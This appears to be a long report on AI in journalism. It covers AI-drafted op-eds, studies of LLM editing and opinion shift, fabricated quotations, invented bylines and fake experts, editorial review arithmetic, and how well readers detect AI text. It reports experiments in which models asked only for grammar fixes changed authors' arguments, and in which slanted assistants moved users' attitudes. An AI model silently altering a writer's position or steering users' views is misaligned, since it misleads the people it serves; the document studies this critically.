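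Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) points out that commentators in finance mostly discussed Druckenmiller's argument, and some praised his use of AI, while Hausmann had been criticized. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, sees a double standard. The three cases can't show whether wealth made the difference, because the papers also had different rules. Ellis said she would not have submitted the column if she had known the publisher's policy. Her university encourages staff to use AI, and Plagiarism Today's *When AI Policies Collide* (2026) treats her case as a conflict between the two policies.

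### The comparison with ghostwriters

Prominent people often put their names to columns that someone else wrote. *AI commentaries are an abomination* (Kennedy, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a staff member or consultant talks to the named author, writes the piece and submits it for their final approval. Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, suspects that Druckenmiller's human staff helped with his earlier columns. In a column quoted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026), Gigot asks how different that is from using AI.

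Whether a ghostwriter or an AI drafted a column, the byline misleads a reader who wants to know who chose the words. Anyone who objects to Druckenmiller's column on that ground alone should object to ghostwriting too. Kennedy does, and wants newspapers to disclose both. He quotes Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter on journalism and takes a milder view. Tofel thinks disclosure matters less because readers roughly understand how a chief executive's column gets written, but that editors must know who or what wrote it and make sure the signatory stands behind every word.

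Elizabeth Spiers writes opinion columns for the *New York Times* under a contract that forbids AI. In *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, she argues that people work out an argument by finding the words for it, so a writer who outsources the language also outsources the thinking. This objection applies almost as well to a politician whose aide writes the column. Spiers also says that AI systems cannot reason, which is no longer a serious objection to current models. She is more convincing when she says that readers of a column want the opinion of a specific person, and that a model pulls the argument towards consensus.

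That pull would make AI drafting different from ghostwriting. Ghostwriters each have their own habits, so they distort their clients' views in different ways. If the same few models draft or edit for everyone, and all shift views in the same direction, the distortions add up across an opinion page.

### What happens to the argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. In the latter group, 28 had the model write less than 40 percent of the text, if any, and the other 27 were heavy users.

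A larger OpenAI model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This increase is relative, so if 40 percent of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 68 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs.

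The comparison has a serious weakness because people chose whether to be heavy users. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more likely both to write a neutral essay and to let a model do the writing. That would produce the same pattern even if the model had no effect. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 would have avoided this problem, but the 68.9 percent figure leaves out the light users. The comparison is also between different people, so it does not show what any heavy user would have argued without the model.

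The researchers' editing test avoids this problem, because they decided which texts the models edited. It uses 86 short opinion pieces about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft and the student had revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, all small models, with five kinds of request:

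- improve the essay in general;
- make only the necessary corrections;
- correct the grammar without changing the content;
- complete the essay;
- expand on its ideas.

Software converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved a short way from their drafts, in many directions. The models' revisions moved further, mostly towards support for self-driving cars. They moved least when the models were asked for minimal or grammatical edits, but still moved a good deal.

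Some of the changes were stylistic. When the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. Fewer pronouns meant less first-person writing, and the models tended to replace arguments from personal experience with statistics and general reasoning. A column edited this way can lose much of its author's voice even if its position stays the same.

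In other cases the position changed too. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the new reason contradicted. An author who checked only the conclusion could easily miss the contradiction.

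The requests for grammar corrections came with the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims and evidence, so the models had mixed instructions. This can't explain the whole effect, because the changes were larger when the researchers left the comments out. A bigger limitation is that embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so the distances don't show how many essays ended up with a different conclusion. The evidence for that is mainly examples. Larger models might also follow a request for grammar corrections more closely. None of the five requests was to shorten the text, as Hausmann did, although condensing a draft involves deciding which reasons and qualifications to cut.

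### Authors who approve the result

Authors can read the model's version and reject what they don't like, as Druckenmiller says he does. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each rated how far they agreed with three political propositions, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

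The writers changed the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry.

The AI versions also made writers seem more alike. Those who had sounded least confident in their own words gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who had already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. This is a loss for columnists, because readers who know that a writer is usually cautious can infer from a confident column that the writer is unusually sure, and they can no longer do so if a model makes every column confident.

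The distortions were smaller when the model had more of the author's own text. Across 20 scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only the rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. This gives some support to Hausmann and Ellis, who both say they supplied a lot of text. But some distortion remained. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more, and telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the distortion by about a point, which could be chance.

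These results seem to contradict the neutral essays in the other experiment, but the difference may come from what the models were asked to do. In the British study, the model always received the writer's position and had to argue for it. In the American study, people could just ask the model whether money leads to happiness, and models often answer such questions by presenting both sides. If so, whether a model makes the opinions in a column milder depends on how much of a position the author gives it.

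Röttger and colleagues measured distortion against the paragraph each person had written alone, which may have expressed their opinion poorly. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their view better. Yet most writers said they did not want AI to make their political positions seem more extreme. Many of them approved text that did, probably because the change in any one paragraph was too small to notice.

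### When the assistant changes the writer's mind

A model may also influence what the author believes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say in a survey afterwards that they held that opinion.

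Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues found a similar effect in two later experiments with 2,582 people, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. As participants typed, an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side of an issue. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people with felony convictions, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the side the suggestions favoured.

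*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people use such an assistant, offers an explanation. People writing alone search their memory for things to say, but when the assistant makes suggestions, they switch to judging and elaborating on those. Even if they accept only ideas they find reasonable, they may never think of the ones they would have had without it.

Both sets of experiments used deliberately slanted assistants and surveyed participants right after they finished writing, so the results don't show how large an ordinary chatbot's effect would be or how long it would last. Druckenmiller, who has decades of experience in financial markets, is much less likely to change his mind about bonds than a volunteer who has given little thought to the question. The risk is greater for a commentator who writes about a new subject every week and asks a model for arguments before forming a view.

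### Testing the editors' criteria

Gigot judges contributors' columns by where the argument came from. By their authors' accounts, all three columns meet this standard. It also fits the reason people read Druckenmiller. Spiers notes that his view of the bond market was common on Wall Street and interesting mainly because it came from Bessent's former mentor.

But an editor can't see where an argument came from. Gigot relied on the paper's long relationship with Druckenmiller. A first-time contributor has no such relationship, so in practice the criterion favours people whom editors already know. The argument is also hard to separate from the selection of material. An 800-word column can hold only a fiftieth of the 40,000 words that Ellis uploaded. The ideas may all have been hers, but if Copilot chose among them, it made some of the choices that readers attribute to her judgement.

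Gigot does not apply this criterion to his own staff, who are not allowed to let AI draft a column or editorial. He told readers that half the fun of Holman Jenkins, a *Journal* columnist, is his idiosyncratic style. Treating staff columnists differently from an investor makes sense for style, since few people read an investor for his prose. It is less convincing for judgement, which readers expect from both.

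The *Financial Times* and the publisher of *The Sydney Morning Herald* instead focus on whether AI produced the wording. Editors applying this rule don't have to guess what the author was thinking. The editing experiment supports the rule, because models asked only to correct grammar sometimes changed the author's argument. However, the rule also prohibits uses that may do little harm. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff, who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread and to suggest subheadings and some better phrasings. Crikey admitted that it had not sent her its guidelines, according to Tobitt. The rule also doesn't cover human ghostwriters, so it would allow a column whose argument an aide had invented, even though Hausmann broke it by using AI to shorten his own draft.

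Druckenmiller pointed to his willingness to answer for the column: "My name is on the piece. It's my message." Tofel's stricter version requires the person signing to stand behind every word, which usefully covers facts, arguments and wording, whoever or whatever produced them. But approval is easy to give. The writers in the British study approved most of the AI paragraphs unchanged, including some that gave readers an impression the writers had said they did not want to give.

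An editor who wants more than the author's approval could call and ask why a particular paragraph is there, what evidence supports it and which objection worries the author most. An author who had only skimmed a model's draft would probably do badly. The call would test whether the author can defend the column, which matters more to readers than a signature. It would not prove that the author reached the view independently, because someone persuaded by a model can defend that view just as sincerely. For a guest expert, this conversation and a plain account of how the text was produced seem a better test than a detector score or a long acquaintance. If people read a columnist partly for the writing, the words should also be the columnist's own.

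### A review that contained another critic's words

In January 2026 the *New York Times* published a review by the freelance critic Alex Preston of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by Jean-Baptiste Andrea. A reader noticed that some of the review's language and details resembled those in Christobel Kent's earlier review of the novel in *The Guardian*. Preston told the *Times* that he had used an AI tool on his own draft and had failed to identify and remove material the tool added from Kent's review. He apologised to Kent and to both newspapers, and the *Times* stopped working with him, Tobitt reports.

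Nothing in this account suggests that Preston was insincere about the novel. He wrote his own draft and accepted responsibility as soon as the problem came to light. He might well have passed Gigot's test, but neither that nor his willingness to answer for the review would have stopped Kent's words from appearing under his name. A rule against AI wording would have prevented this if he had followed it.

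Copied wording is harder to check than a quotation, because the writer does not know which source to search, or even that there is one. The best precaution is to compare the writer's draft with the model's version and search for every phrase the model added. This is manageable for a book review, since the most likely sources are other reviews of the same book. It is harder for a column on tariffs or interest rates, where a phrase could come from any of thousands of articles.

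Human ghostwriters can copy too, and the person who signs the text suffers for it. Kennedy asks why Joe Biden could use his speechwriters' words in the 1988 presidential race but had to withdraw after using those of Neil Kinnock, the British Labour leader. One answer is that speechwriters agree to let someone else use their words, while Kinnock and Kent had not. A writer who accepts a well-turned sentence from a chatbot usually can't tell whether it is a new combination of ordinary words or was copied from someone who never agreed to its use.

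## Why editors miss errors and invented authors

Publishers as different as Cleveland.com, the *Wall Street Journal* and Brown Brothers Media all say that a person reviews AI-assisted work before publication, according to statements Tobitt quotes. A rough calculation shows how many errors such a review can miss.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that an AI-drafted article makes 30 factual claims and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent, so 26 percent of such articles contain at least one error. An editor who catches 70 percent of errors lowers the risk per claim to 0.3 percent, but about 9 percent of the published articles still contain an error. For *n* claims, an error rate of *e* per claim and an editor who catches a share *c* of the errors,

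share of articles with an error = 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

| Error rate per claim | No review | Editor catches 70% | Editor catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 26% | 9% | 3% |
| 3% | 60% | 24% | 9% |

The rates in the table are illustrative, and the formula assumes that errors are independent. Real errors often cluster. For example, a model that works from the wrong document may get five facts wrong in one article. With clustering, the same error rate would produce fewer articles with errors, but more errors in each of them.

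The audit of American newspapers found errors in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated, after whatever editing they had received. If each of the 100 articles contained 30 claims and errors occurred independently, about 1.7 percent of the published claims were wrong.

With an error rate of 1 percent per claim, an editor would have to catch about 97 percent of errors to reduce the share of faulty articles to 1 percent. Two editors who each catch 70 percent would reduce it to about 3 percent if they miss errors independently. If both read for spelling and clarity without opening the sources, the second adds very little.

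### Errors that read well

Bad writing can often show editors where to check the facts, since a reporter who misspells a name may have been careless about other things too. A language model writes just as smoothly when it invents something. The work of Victoria Goldiee, a freelancer whose articles quoted several people who say they never spoke to her, shows the difference. The Local, a Toronto magazine that investigated her, found awkward phrasing and ungrammatical sentences in an article from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The later articles with the disputed quotations were far more polished.

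Errors of interpretation are harder to notice than wrong dates, because a model's version of someone's views tends to resemble their real views. Goldiee's article for the *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland* quoted Elaine Sutherland, an emeritus law professor, who did not remember ever speaking to her. Sutherland told The Local that the quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". The journal's editor, Joshua King, said the quotations in the article had raised no red flags because they were what he would have expected those people to say. An editor's knowledge of the field made the invention more convincing in this case, but such knowledge helps much more in catching false facts. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* quotes a magazine editor who received a well-written 3,000-word article on a familiar subject and immediately saw several things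 that could not be true.

A model's good record can also make an editor less careful. If the error rate fell to 0.1 percent per claim, only about 3 percent of 30-claim articles would contain an error, and an editor would have a better than even chance of seeing 20 error-free articles in a row. The editor might naturally read the next one less closely. This is an inference from the numbers, not a finding about how editors behave, but it suggests that better models won't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to catch.

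Checking also takes up time that the publisher hoped to save. Suppose a model saves a reporter 90 minutes of drafting. If each claim takes four minutes to trace to a source, checking 30 claims takes two hours. A reporter who did the interviews already has notes and knows which facts are uncertain, while someone checking a model's draft may have neither advantage. Waugh's count implies a pace of nine minutes an article at Quartz, which would give a reporter 18 seconds to check each of 30 claims and no time to write. An editor under that pressure will probably check only what looks doubtful.

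### Edited drafts that still had errors

In November 2022 the personal finance team at the technology site CNET began testing an in-house AI tool that drafted short explainers, and it published 77 of them. Editors made the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. After critics pointed out factual errors in one story, the team audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53 percent.

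Connie Guglielmo, then editor-in-chief, said a small number of the stories needed substantial correction and several others had minor problems, such as transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language. So the 53 percent includes some faults that would hardly have misled anyone. Measuring how many errors the tool added would also require a similar audit of explainers that people wrote. But the same team that had edited the stories found the errors once it looked for them, which suggests that the editors had first read mainly for other things, such as clarity. Transposed numbers are easy to miss in that kind of reading because the wrong figure often looks as reasonable as the right one.

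Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, the book about AI with false quotations mentioned earlier, had more editing than almost any news article gets. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but 26 quotations still did not hold up. He says he and his editors caught the errors that "announced themselves", such as dead links and false document numbers, and missed some that read cleanly.

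If each of the five rounds had independently caught 70 percent of the errors, only 0.24 percent would have survived. For 26 to survive, the manuscript would have needed more than 10,000 false quotations, but the whole book has only a little over 400 citations. The editors must have kept missing the same errors, or some errors must have entered late. Rosenbaum's account supports both explanations, since he says that AI "fixed" some quotations while he was editing. An editor might therefore check a quotation in the second round and never learn that it had changed by the fourth.

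Rosenbaum has an interest in describing his errors as hard to catch, but some were easy to check. One was a quotation attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher that she had never said. For the new edition, he confirmed the correct wording by texting her.

Short texts have fewer claims to check, but errors can still get through. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that when the *Daily Beast* tested AI-written summaries of about 150 words, an error got through despite the precautions.

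### Reviews that never happened

The King Features reading list ran in May 2025 in a summer supplement to the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. Fortune (2025) reports that more than half of its books did not exist, and that Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who wrote it, admitted he had not double-checked what the AI produced. The *Sun-Times* said the supplement had gone into the paper "without review from our editorial team".

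This was among the easiest kinds of AI text to check, since anyone could have searched for the titles. The writer, the syndicator and the newspapers could all have done so, but each apparently left it to someone else. King Features had a strict policy against creating content with AI, but enforcing it required someone to check the work.

A Belgian publisher gave conflicting accounts of whether anyone had reviewed its AI articles. In June 2025 the broadcaster VRT found invented writers with AI-generated portraits on the Belgian sites of *Elle* and *Marie Claire*. One of them, "Claire De Wilde", was credited with just under half of the articles that *Marie Claire* published there that year. An executive at the publisher, Ventures Media, called the practice a test and said the articles "have not been editorially reviewed", Tobitt reports. The articles now carry a notice that the editorial team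 reviewed and edited them. Staff may have done so afterwards, but the notice gives no date for the review.

Sometimes the published text shows that nobody read the final version. Halfway through a May 2026 *Telegraph* article about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping, a paragraph offered two more subheadings to maintain an "authoritative, broadsheet pace". An April 2026 article on the site Space Daily opened with a model's remark that it now had all the verified sources it needed. An editor reading either article in full would surely have noticed. The *Telegraph* paragraph may have got in after the last edit, if someone asked a chatbot to polish the finished article. The paper declined to comment.

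### Writers whose identity nobody checked

In May 2025 *Wired* published a feature about couples who marry inside games such as Minecraft, by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. It quoted a Chicago wedding officiant who does not seem to exist. Nothing alarmed the editors while they worked on the story, and the writer answered their notes promptly. Then she failed to supply the details the payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. A suspicious editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both judged it likely to be human. *Wired* retracted the story only after examining its details. It admitted that the story had not received a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor, and that first-time contributors should generally get both.

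Business Insider published two first-person essays by Blanchard in April, one about remote work and parenthood and one about having a first child at 45. Such essays often quote nobody and describe private events, so editors have very little to check. The site later removed 38 essays because of concerns about their authors' identity or truthfulness, and said it had found no such problems in its news articles.

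Blanchard drew suspicion in August 2025 when she offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of *Dispatch*, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained with human remains. Furedi could find no such town. When he asked to see the public records requests she had mentioned, she ignored the question. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, traced her byline to at least six publications after Furedi raised the alarm. Another editor had rejected a pitch from Blanchard and made up an example of a suitable source to explain what it lacked. Blanchard replied with a plan to interview that person.

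The Local commissioned a story from Goldiee before looking closely at her past work. Her pitch, about patients paying for "membership medicine", answered an open call from the executive editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, and appealed to him because she seemed to have done so much reporting already. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed and the Canadian magazines she listed as clients had never heard of her. Hune-Brown later suspected that an AI model had generated the pitch from his own call for stories. When he told her on the phone that a professor in one of her articles denied speaking to her, she hung up.

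A publicist confirmed that Goldiee had really interviewed the actor Nico Santos, so not everything under her name was false. One genuine article in a portfolio is therefore weak evidence that the others are genuine, but editors often rely on such portfolios, which helps a false identity spread. An editor who had rejected Blanchard said he might have believed her if he had seen her bylines in well-known publications.

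Editors often could not know what other editors had already discovered. When *Wired* removed Blanchard's story in May, it said only that the article did not meet editorial standards, and she was still sending out pitches in August. The lifestyle site PS had removed two of Goldiee's articles, and Hune-Brown was the third editor in a couple of months to ask its former editor about her. The contributor who used a false identity at the *Mississippi Free Press* had already approached another editor, who saw through him. Publicity helped an American editor who was working on a draft by Goldiee, searched her name again after Hune-Brown's investigation came out, and found the investigation, as The Local describes in a follow-up.

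At the *Mississippi Free Press*, most of the warning signs were available before the column ran. After the mismatched invoice made him suspicious, the opinion editor found that the social media links in the writer's emails led nowhere and that the portrait was AI-generated. He then checked other recent submissions and found several more AI columns by invented authors, according to the publication. He pulled three planned columns because they showed similar signs.

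### What an invented person earns

Writing a good pitch used to take knowledge and effort, so a good pitch was some evidence that its sender could do the work. A model can now produce one in seconds. On January 21, 2026, three editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, received nearly identical pitches within three minutes. Krichel (2026), in *Who’s Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?*, followed up on two of them, and both senders gave the same portfolio site, which carried yet another name. One sender agreed to a video call, in which he denied using AI and said that he lived in Nigeria, worked part-time as a journalist and did not plan to speak to any sources.

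Business Insider reportedly pays $230 for a commission, and Outrider, an American non-profit that published Goldiee, pays $1,000 for an article. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fraudster spends two minutes on each pitch and one in a hundred leads to a $230 sale. The fraudster earns $230 for three hours and 20 minutes of pitching, plus the time to generate the essay. If editors spend five minutes on each of the 99 failed pitches, they lose more than eight hours in total. Under these assumptions, pitching could still be worthwhile for the fraudster despite the very low success rate. Hune-Brown points out that a fee too small to cover real interviews in North America can be decent money in a country where living costs less.

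AI-generated submissions also hurt honest newcomers. The *National Observer*'s editor-in-chief, Jimmy Thomson, commissioned a story on short-term rentals in Indigenous territories, then received a draft with no characters and only unnamed sources. He stopped the story after running the draft through AI detectors, but told Krichel that publication had been "close". Neither he nor Hune-Brown has put out an open call since. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes an editor at a British tabloid who receives "a blizzard" of AI pitches.

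Companies can profit from fake experts without charging the publication anything. Reporters post requests for comment on services such as Qwoted, and companies reply with a specialist to quote. The article often names the company or links to its site, and links from established news outlets help a site rank higher on Google. In April 2025 Press Gazette found that sellers of CBD oil, vapes, sex toys and essays were apparently using invented or dubious experts in this way. Publishers removed or amended dozens of stories.

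The method still worked more than a year later. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times in a few months, including in Vice, where she advised readers on which wall colour calms an anxious dog. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no trace of her practice, and her online profiles all led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. An expert like this never invoices the newspaper, so the problem that exposed Blanchard at *Wired* would not have come up. Qwoted removed her profile after her details proved false.

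Some invented writers also appear to be used for promotion. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets* (Dupré, 2026) describes Press Gazette's investigation of four apparently non-existent freelancers who promoted particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including Forbes and HuffPost.

### Publishers that invent their own staff

More careful vetting of freelancers would not help when the publisher itself invents the author, because no editor is being fooled. An invented biography can let a publisher claim experience it would otherwise have to pay for. In November 2023 Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of people who did not exist. One reviewer had supposedly spent much of his life outdoors, but his portrait was for sale on a site for AI-generated headshots.

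The magazine's publisher at the time, the Arena Group, blamed its supplier, AdVon Commerce, and passed on AdVon's assurance that people had written all the articles under pen names. Two people disputed this to Futurism. In an AdVon training video obtained by Futurism, a manager opened a list of yoga mats credited to one of the invented reviewers. AdVon's system labelled the list's source as "AI". The video is hard to reconcile with AdVon's assurance, though it doesn't show how AdVon produced every review.

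Brown Brothers Media bought established sites. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company fired many of its writers and published thousands of AI-generated articles a month on those sites. It claimed more than 50 million page views a month in 2025, a figure that outsiders can't easily verify. At Space Daily, which had covered space for three decades, the company's invented authors included a former NASA engineer and a medical researcher at the European Space Agency. The agency said it had no record of the researcher working there, according to *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026). The company admitted that some of its contributors and their credentials were not real and said it had stopped using such bylines in May 2026.

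This business depended heavily on Google, which often put the company's articles at the top of its news recommendations. Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that Google seemed to take no lasting action until the investigation appeared, and that by September 30 the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. The Arena Group has since renamed itself Paradium.AI and describes itself as an AI company. Dupré (2026) reports in *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically* that it lost $3.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 and attributed its results to lower traffic, including from Google.

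### How the cases came to light

| Case | Who noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard at *Wired* | An editor there, after publication | An unusual payment request |
| Blanchard elsewhere | The editor of *Dispatch*, then Press Gazette | A town that does not exist |
| Goldiee | The editor of The Local | An interviewee who had never heard of her |
| *Mississippi Free Press* | Its opinion editor, after publication | An invoice in another name |
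| *The Future of Truth* | A *New York Times* reporter | A quotation with no citation |
| *Sports Illustrated* | Futurism | A portrait for sale online |
| *Harper's Bazaar* in the Netherlands | An author whose book it had recommended | A wrong summary of his plot |

Two publications each discovered through problems with payment that a writer was invented, after the article had run. A false name can go unnoticed through months of emails, but it causes trouble when a publisher asks for bank details.

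In the Dutch case, the novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss read a list of the five best Dutch books of 2024 and found that it described his own book incorrectly. He asked ChatGPT what the book was about and got a similar description. The magazine corrected the article without telling him whether AI had written it. Its publisher admitted that AI had written the article only when the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked.

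Rival reporters have found many of the invented newsrooms, sometimes by trying to contact the staff. A reporter who tried to reach the correspondents of We News, a Canadian site, in October 2026 got error messages for all of them, according to The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026). *Real journalists matter in an AI world* (Deegan, 2026) describes how the newspaper *Nunatsiaq News* exposed another site's invented correspondent for Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic. These reporters had an advantage over ordinary readers because they knew who was covering their area.

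The known cases don't show how common error or fraud is. If 50 cases are known and outsiders expose half of all cases, the true number is 100, but if they expose one in fifty, it is 2,500. Nobody knows which is closer. The known cases also over-represent fraudsters who made easily checked mistakes, such as naming a town that anyone could look up, and the list may be growing partly because more people are looking. The 38 essays that Business Insider removed had raised concerns, which doesn't mean that all of them were proven to be invented.

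Calculating an error rate means checking every item in a defined set, including those nobody has complained about. CNET did this for its explainers, and NRC did it for Vandermeersch's newsletter. The resulting rates describe only one tool and one writer.

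## How readers are misled when they are not told

When a false statement gets past an editor, the damage depends on whether readers believe it. Few have time to check the claims in an ordinary news story, and many may not know how. Pew Research Center found that only a quarter of American adults are at least somewhat confident that other people would know what steps to take. Most readers therefore have to judge a story by what they can see, such as the outlet, the byline, the tone and any sources it cites. An AI-written newspaper article can have all of these, and Russell and colleagues found in their audit of American newspapers that readers rarely learn AI was involved.

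### What readers use instead of checking

Readers usually have good reason to trust an outlet that has been accurate for years. But it earned that record with stories that reporters wrote and editors checked, and the record may not hold for content produced without those checks. The *Chicago Sun-Times*, for example, put its name on a reading list that its editorial team had not reviewed. An outlet's reputation can also lead people to trust a chatbot. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which people trusted an AI answer significantly more if it cited a news brand they trusted. Reeves writes from the publishers' side, and the result suits their argument that AI companies depend on them. This trust can mislead readers, because a chatbot can cite a trusted outlet and still misreport it.

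Evidence on bylines is thinner, but readers seem to assume a human author by default. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed Americans short political messages and asked who had most likely written them. Of those who read an AI-generated message, 94.4 percent thought a person had written it, compared with 94.7 percent for human-written messages. The experiment was in late 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so readers may be more suspicious now. Still, an invented byline such as "Claire De Wilde" confirms what most readers already assume.

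Tone can make a writer seem knowledgeable. Participants in Bai and colleagues' study rated the writers of the AI messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers. The messages also differed in content, so tone may explain only part of this. The broadcasters that tested chatbots in 2025 complained that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote answers like polished news articles, in a confident tone that masked missing sources (Ponsford, 2025, *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*).

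Showing a chatbot's uncertainty can reduce users' trust in it. In an experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed people Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw each passage highlighted in a colour that indicated the model's confidence in it. They trusted the answers less than people who saw no highlighting, even when the highlighting marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. A company that wants people to trust its chatbot therefore has little reason to show them where the chatbot is unsure.

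Li and Aral found that links, by contrast, raised trust, and that invalid or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate the answers, which came with zero, one or five links. Some links were random, taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant links but more than those with none, and one link raised trust as much as five. They checked links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10 percent, and hovering over a link's number to see the web address counted as a check.

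People who checked also trusted the answers less, either because they saw a bad link or because they were already doubtful. Both studies tested chatbot answers, not news articles. The participants also had little at stake, so someone looking up a drug's side effects might check more often.

### Recognising AI writing

Readers could take extra care with AI-written text if they recognised it, but most people do little better than guess. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, which gave 24 estimates of how well people identify AI text. Only two were clearly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. One came from a very small study in which people chatted with an unseen partner. Those who knew in advance that their partner might be an AI were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who were not warned, as newspaper readers usually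 are not.

The review's test is strict because it treats a study with two judges as a sample of two, however many texts they read. Two people who screened application statements for a physical therapy course identified the AI-written ones with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, yet under this test their results did not count as clearly better than guessing. Most of the texts in the review were things like restaurant reviews, student essays and medical reports, so the results may not carry over to news.

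In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants read news fragments and rated whether a person or a machine had written each one. Their ratings were practically the same for human and AI-generated fragments. The study is weak because about 98 percent of the fragments were AI-generated, which left few human ones for comparison. Its numbers also conflict, since the paper reports 2,318 judgments, but 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments would have made at least 5,270.

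*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), is stronger evidence about news and magazine articles. It paired articles from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, with AI versions that had the same headlines. Nine hired readers judged a first batch of 60 articles by GPT-4o and human writers:

| | Four readers who rarely or never write with AI | Five readers who often do |
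|---|---|---|
| AI articles they caught | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles they wrongly flagged | about 52% | about 4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers were guessing, yet they were almost as confident as the experienced readers. They took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, though news reports are supposed to be neutral. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse. They also noticed that people repeat "says", while models switch to words like "notes" or "explains".

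The five experienced readers then judged another 240 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or altered to sound more human. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles. Individual readers were less reliable. One caught at least 87 percent of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but 17 percent of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none after the researchers told that model to sound human.

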